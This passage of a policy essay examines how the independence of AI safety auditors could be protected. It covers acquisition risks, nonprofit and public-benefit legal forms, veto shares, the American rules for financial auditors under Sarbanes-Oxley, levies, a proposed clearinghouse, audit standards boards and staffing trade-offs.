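Anthropic's 10% would be worth $125 million. A damaging report could probably cost Anthropic much more than that, so it would care more about the report than about its shares in the auditor. Investors sometimes negotiate a right to match any offer for a firm. If Anthropic had that right, the auditor would have a particular reason to see Anthropic as its future owner. Goodfire's case suggests that OpenAI might still give the auditor access, though Goodfire's work at OpenAI is hardly an audit.

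The security company is the safest of the three buyers, and customers seem willing to treat such a company as neutral. Sacra lists Protect AI among the neutral alternatives to Promptfoo, even though Palo Alto Networks announced a deal to buy it in 2025. Auditors hoping for this kind of sale also have a reason to be harsh, because the buyer wants a team known for finding faults. They might exaggerate, but exaggeration is easier to correct than leniency because a developer has the evidence and the motive to publicly dispute a report it thinks is too harsh, but will keep quiet about one that is too kind.

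The security company could also decide that its new experts would make it more money by building software than by auditing. If it moved them to that work, OpenAI and Anthropic would lose an auditor even though neither had bought it.

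## Ownership and funding rules that could protect auditors

The owners of an audit firm can give up the right to sell it to a developer, but investors will then pay less for its shares. Rules about staff and side business cost a firm less, and American accountants have worked under such rules for more than 20 years. A rule that changes who pays the auditor might help most, but no auditor of a leading AI developer is known to work under one.

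### Legal forms that limit a sale

A nonprofit has no shares, so OpenAI could not buy METR as it bought Promptfoo. American law also keeps a charity's assets in charitable use. The directors can sell its software or its name, but only at a fair price, and they must spend the money on the charity's purpose. These rules protect the charity's money better than its work. When Apollo became a company, the old nonprofit was paid, but the work moved to a business that investors can sell. A developer could also hire most of a nonprofit's staff, which would leave it with money but unable to run audits.

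A nonprofit has no shares to sell to venture capital funds, so it must rely on donations and earned revenue. Transluce said in an appeal for donations that earned revenue made up about 20% of its funding and that it hoped to build this into a sustainable business.

Apollo and Goodfire are public benefit corporations, a legal form that protects directors who refuse a developer's offer. In Delaware, where many American start-ups incorporate, directors of an ordinary company usually have to seek the best price once they decide to sell control. Directors of a public benefit corporation may also weigh its public purpose, so they could accept $1 billion from a security company instead of $5 billion from a developer. But they don't have to reject the higher bid, and the shareholders who would profit from it elect them. Customers and insurers who rely on the firm's reports cannot sue to stop the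 sale. Investors face only a small risk that the directors will turn down the highest offer, which helps explain how Goodfire could raise $150 million.

A veto share is stricter. The firm gives a trust one special share, which earns no profit but lets the trustees block any sale of the firm or any attempt to abolish the veto. No AI auditor is known to have one, but the German search engine Ecosia gave a foundation such a veto in 2018. Reuters, whose news also depends on a reputation for independence, created a founders share when it listed on the stock market in 1984, and its rules stopped any shareholder from owning more than 15%. Yet in 2008 the trustees let the Thomson family's company take a majority because they thought it would make Reuters stronger. An audit firm's trustees might make the same choice if the firm were running out of money and a developer offered to rescue it. Investors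 dislike the veto because trustees with no money at stake could block a sale that every shareholder wanted.

A firm could instead promise by contract never to sell to a company it has audited. But the people who sign a contract can agree to cancel it, and if only the founders and investors signed, a $5 billion offer would give them all a reason to do so. Someone who would lose from the sale therefore needs the right to enforce the promise. For example, the firm's contract to audit Anthropic could let Anthropic go to court if the firm tried to sell itself to OpenAI. The promise should also cover a deal to hire the whole team. Otherwise a developer could take on the staff without buying the company, as Anthropic did with Humanloop. No AI auditor has announced such a promise.

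The ban would deter investors because it removes the richest buyers. Suppose investors see a 20% chance of selling a firm to a developer for $5 billion, a 20% chance of selling it to a security company for $1 billion, and otherwise expect nothing. The firm is then worth $1.2 billion on average. If the firm bans sales to developers, and a security company buys it for $1 billion whenever a developer would have bought it, it is worth $400 million. To raise $100 million, the founders would have to give up 25% of the firm instead of about 8%.

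More than 100 people, including the heads of several evaluation organisations, have endorsed at least the principle of such a ban. They signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (18 September 2026), which opposes AI developers owning or governing embedded evaluators. They signed as individuals, so the letter does not commit their organisations.

### The American model for financial auditors

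In 2002, after the collapse of Enron and the telephone company WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It strengthened an auditor independence rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, already enforced. The SEC asks whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would think the auditor capable of impartial judgement. The SEC also bans specific arrangements outright, so nobody has to prove what an auditor was thinking. None of these bans applies to AI safety audits, but the table shows how they might work there.

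| Threat | American rule for financial auditors | Likely effect in AI auditing |
|---|---|---|
| The client owns part of the auditor | The client may not hold, or have agreed to buy, any direct investment in the audit firm | Goodfire could not audit Anthropic while Anthropic held its stake |
| The auditor owns part of the client | The audit team, its managers, the partners in the lead partner's office and their immediate families may hold no shares in the client | A former OpenAI employee would have to sell their OpenAI shares before auditing the company |
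| An auditor takes a job with the client | If a team member takes a top finance post at the client, the whole firm must wait a year before auditing it | METR would lose Anthropic for a year if a METR assessor became its head of safety |
| A client's employee joins the auditor | That person may not audit any period in which they worked for the client | Someone who left OpenAI in 2025 could not judge its safety work from that year |
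| The auditor sells the client other services | Bans on bookkeeping, designing financial systems, internal audit and several other services; the client's audit committee must approve the rest | Apollo probably could not audit a developer that used Watcher |
| The auditor gets too friendly | The lead partner must leave the account after five years | A new person would lead METR's reviews of Anthropic |

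The ban on agreed purchases applies only once the parties sign, so it might not cover months of earlier talks like those between OpenAI and Goodfire. A rule for AI auditors should apply from the first serious conversation about price.

The one-year cooling-off rule would need a bigger change. It penalises an audit firm when an employee leaves to join a client, which gives colleagues a reason to discourage such moves. But an AI developer could use the rule to get rid of an unwelcome auditor by hiring one member of its team. A large company that did this to its financial auditor would still have to find another big firm, whereas an AI developer might welcome the delay. It would be safer to let the firm continue the audit and bar its former employee from dealing with it.

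Sarbanes-Oxley also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that the SEC supervises. The board inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies every year, and smaller firms at least every three years. Inspectors review selected audits to check whether the evidence supported the auditor's opinion. The board can fine a firm or stop it from auditing listed companies. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through a compulsory fee, so it does not depend on the audit firms for its funding.

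Inspections have not made poor audits rare. In 2024 the inspectors found that the auditor had too little evidence in about 39% of the audits they reviewed, and in about 20% of those by the four largest firms. The inspectors deliberately choose many risky audits, and too little evidence doesn't prove that a company's accounts were wrong, but these rates are still high more than 20 years after the reform. The inspectors also had their own problem with job moves. KPMG, one of the four, hired a former PCAOB employee and obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle an SEC case over this and other misconduct.

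After the reform, companies still pay their own financial auditors, just as AI developers do under a developer-pays arrangement. A committee of the company's independent directors now chooses the audit firm. This is better than letting executives choose who checks their figures, but the auditor still has a financial incentive to keep the client.

It also left the largest companies with four firms to choose from: Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. A bank that buys banned services from two of them and wants to replace a third has only one left. Regulators also hesitate to punish such a firm severely. Arthur Andersen collapsed after prosecutors charged it in 2002. When KPMG admitted selling fraudulent tax shelters in 2005, prosecutors accepted a $456 million penalty and deferred prosecution, and many observers thought they feared leaving only three large firms. Some kinds of AI auditing already have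 fewer well-known specialists than that, so a regulator would find it hard to shut one down.

### Shares, job offers and side business

Evaluators can adopt some protections voluntarily, as Transluce does in its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, updated on 3 November 2026. Transluce owns no shares in developers. No one may evaluate a developer's systems for Transluce if they work for that developer or have a significant financial interest in it, counting the interests of spouses and dependants. Developers may pay for evaluations, but Transluce promises to disclose when they do, and by November it had done no paid evaluations.

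The policy also discloses that in 2025 Transluce got 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as gifts without conditions. The larger figure is more than twice the accountants' 15% threshold. The Anthropic donors may well want tough audits, but their wealth probably depends on the company's share price, so a damaging report on Anthropic could reduce Transluce's income even if no donor wanted to punish it. The same donors could also become richer if Transluce published a damaging report on OpenAI, where it is now working. Transluce promises to disclose funding from a developer's immediate competitors and their employees when it publishes results, so readers would at least know about this second conflict.

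The policy does not cap such gifts or require a cooling-off period for new staff. It also counts only donors who worked for a developer when they gave. If someone left Anthropic on Monday with a large shareholding and gave Transluce $1 million on Tuesday, the gift would not count toward the 32%.

AEF-1 has a similar gap. According to Bak-Coleman, its checklist covers whether evaluators work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not recent jobs, past consulting or job offers. One member of METR's team for its November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company. METR disclosed this, but the correct answer to the checklist's question about employment was still "No". Bak-Coleman also notes that METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, credited Tom Cunningham but did not list his recent OpenAI job in the checklist. By comparison,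 the journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

METR's disclosure was honest, but disclosure is a weak remedy for bias from job offers. Credit analysts were most generous to the companies they were about to join, and readers cannot tell which parts of a report a job offer influenced. American accountants must report job talks with a company they are auditing and leave the audit until the talks end. AI auditors could adopt that rule immediately, and each time it applied, they would lose one person from one audit.

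Shares are harder to deal with, as Barnes found when she tried to get rid of hers. Brundage and colleagues suggest a public register of auditors' financial interests. They leave open how to treat index funds, which may hold developers' shares. An exemption for broad funds seems sensible, since one audit would barely affect their value. If OpenAI and Anthropic list on the stock market, their former employees will be able to sell their shares, and auditors will have much less excuse for keeping them.

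The AI Evaluator Forum's letter calls for embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with developers. This rule is simpler than the American list of banned services, but people could disagree about what counts as "significant". It would probably bar Accenture from being an embedded evaluator at Anthropic, because the two companies do so much other business together.

### Who should pay, and who should choose

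A levy would stop an auditor depending on one developer's fees, because each developer would pay into a common fund that pays the auditors. At the illustrative price, four assessments a year would cost each developer about $5.3 million. A levy based on revenue would collect little from a company that trains powerful models but sells little. A levy based on computing power would collect more from that company, but someone would have to check its computing figures.

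The fund would then be the auditor's only large client. If the developers controlled the fund's board, they could agree to stop paying an auditor that had embarrassed them all. An independent board would prevent this, but the auditor would still need each developer to give it access.

A levy works best if the fund also chooses the auditor, as the researchers did in Gujarat, where more honest reports followed. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a version for AI, in which a federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opted in, and assign the audits. It could exclude firms with conflicts of interest and choose one of the rest at random. A developer could object to an assessor on security grounds, as OpenAI can in its pilot with Transluce, but the clearinghouse would decide whether the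 objection was genuine. Auditors could not choose their clients, but they would no longer need to please developers to get work.

The opt-in fee is the weak part, because a developer that expected a bad report could stay out of the clearinghouse. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits before they buy AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence. If those contracts also required developers to join the clearinghouse, a developer that sells to the government would lose them by staying out.

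Long contracts could protect auditors without a new institution. Suppose a developer hires an auditor for five years, cannot cancel except for serious misconduct, and cannot renew. The auditor can publish a harsh report in the second year without risking its fees, and it has no reason to soften a report in the fifth year to win a renewal. It also gets about $6.7 million of predictable income if it does one assessment a year at the illustrative price. The drawback is that it must replace that client when the contract ends, in a field with very few clients. The letter's signatories want funding that evaluators can count on even after unflattering findings, and a fixed-term contract would provide it until the term ends. No AI auditor has published such a contract.

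Governments could also employ auditors directly. In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing systems in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Governments tended to do more of the work themselves where the risks were severe and uncertain, the checks were difficult and the information was sensitive. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests that need access to a model's inner workings or could reveal how to build weapons. Private firms could check company procedures and most security, and run simpler tests through an API, under government supervision.

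One comparison of countries estimates that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of public staff. At AVERI's planned cost per person, 300 staff would cost about $139 million a year. The comparison describes how countries divide the work but does not measure which division catches more faults. Its staffing estimate is probably too low now because it assumed an American industry worth $25 billion a year, its size in 2024.

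Government auditors do not need a developer's fees, but they answer to politicians. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue in their Federation of American Scientists proposal that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more exposed to partisan pressure. This is one reason they prefer private auditors under federal oversight. Private bodies with a public role can also come under political pressure. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate did not agree.

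### Who would check the auditors

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* for a permanent board that keeps revising its guidance, because a fixed standard for AI goes out of date within a year or so. They want auditors to report a serious fault even if the developer fixes it during the audit, since the fault reveals something about how the company works. They also want the confidentiality agreements between auditors and developers to be public. A board could insist on this for all auditors, which a single auditor can hardly do while negotiating for access.

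Brundage and colleagues want a board with more power, modelled on the PCAOB. It could repeat an audit with a second team and withdraw accreditation from a bad auditor. Several governments would appoint its members, so that no single country controlled it. Many of the members would come from outside both AI and auditing.

| | Brundage and colleagues | Manheim and colleagues | Stein and colleagues | Federation of American Scientists |
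|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who audits | Private firms and nonprofits | Outside auditors | Public bodies for the riskiest tests, private firms for others | Accredited private auditors |
| Who oversees them | A nonprofit board whose standards governments approve | A standards board, perhaps with power to accredit | Government | A federal clearinghouse |
| Who pays | Undecided; they list levies, insurers and public pools | Undecided | No detailed plan | Developers that opt in |
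| Who chooses the auditor | Undecided; they see danger in leaving it to developers | Undecided | Government for critical audits | The clearinghouse |

The gaps in the table matter because a board without a funding rule could accredit excellent auditors and still let developers choose the most lenient one. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on other ways to pay auditors by the end of 2026. By December there were proposals but no working fund.

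The field's current standard-setters are insiders. Transluce's *Governance* page says that Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, so it helps to write the standard by which readers judge its work. Bak-Coleman (2026) adds in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member, used to advise Transluce. Dattani also co-founded the AI Underwriting Company, one of AVERI's donors. Such overlap is natural in a small field, and nothing suggests that he has misused it. But a board drawn from these organisations would spend much of its time judging its members' friends.

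Commercial auditors want official rules too. Avani Desai, chief executive of the security audit firm Schellman, asks in her Fortune article of November 2026 who will audit the AI auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that rules would protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless rivals. They are right that competing on price could lower audit standards, although accreditation would also favour established firms like theirs, which already know how to get it.

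Cotra objects that nobody has settled methods for measuring loss-of-control risk, and this applies strongly to accreditation. If a board examined auditors on today's tests, it could reward them for using methods that researchers abandon next year. The board could avoid this by starting with auditors' conduct. Whatever tests an auditor ran, it already makes sense to check whether it declared its conflicts of interest, kept its records and disclosed what the developer withheld.

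### Whether strict rules leave too few auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of advanced AI. Many of the best candidates for this work have worked for a developer or own shares in one. If strict rules excluded them, the remaining auditors might be independent but unable to find subtle faults.

The number of auditors lost depends on whether the rule covers developers other than the former employer. Suppose 300 people work in the field and 30 of them left a developer within the past year. A one-year ban on auditing any developer would exclude all 30. If each were barred only from auditing their former employer, and they came equally from six developers, each developer would have five fewer people available to audit it, less than 2% of the field. The ban on share ownership would exclude more people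 if it covered rivals' shares, but people could avoid it by selling their shares once they were able to.

Brundage and colleagues would also let recent employees work as subcontractors on a narrow technical question while someone else led the audit. The lead auditor might become a figurehead for the subcontractor. They suggest having the lead auditor sign the findings, which would at least give that person a reason to understand them. They also see universities as a large source of talent, because researchers there have many of the technical skills and could use the extra income. Academics would need training, and some also hope for jobs at developers.

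These replies work less well for rules that exclude whole firms. If OpenAI applied the American rules strictly to its four embedded assessors, it would probably have to drop Goodfire, which is helping to improve its training. It would also have to drop Apollo if it bought Watcher. That would leave METR and Transluce, and Transluce gets a third of its income from employees of OpenAI's main rival. A regulator could let a conflicted firm do specialist work for a limited time, as long as the exception was published and an unconflicted auditor signed the report. The regulator would have less reason to make exceptions for individuals, because an audit can usually go ahead without one person who is negotiating a job with the client.
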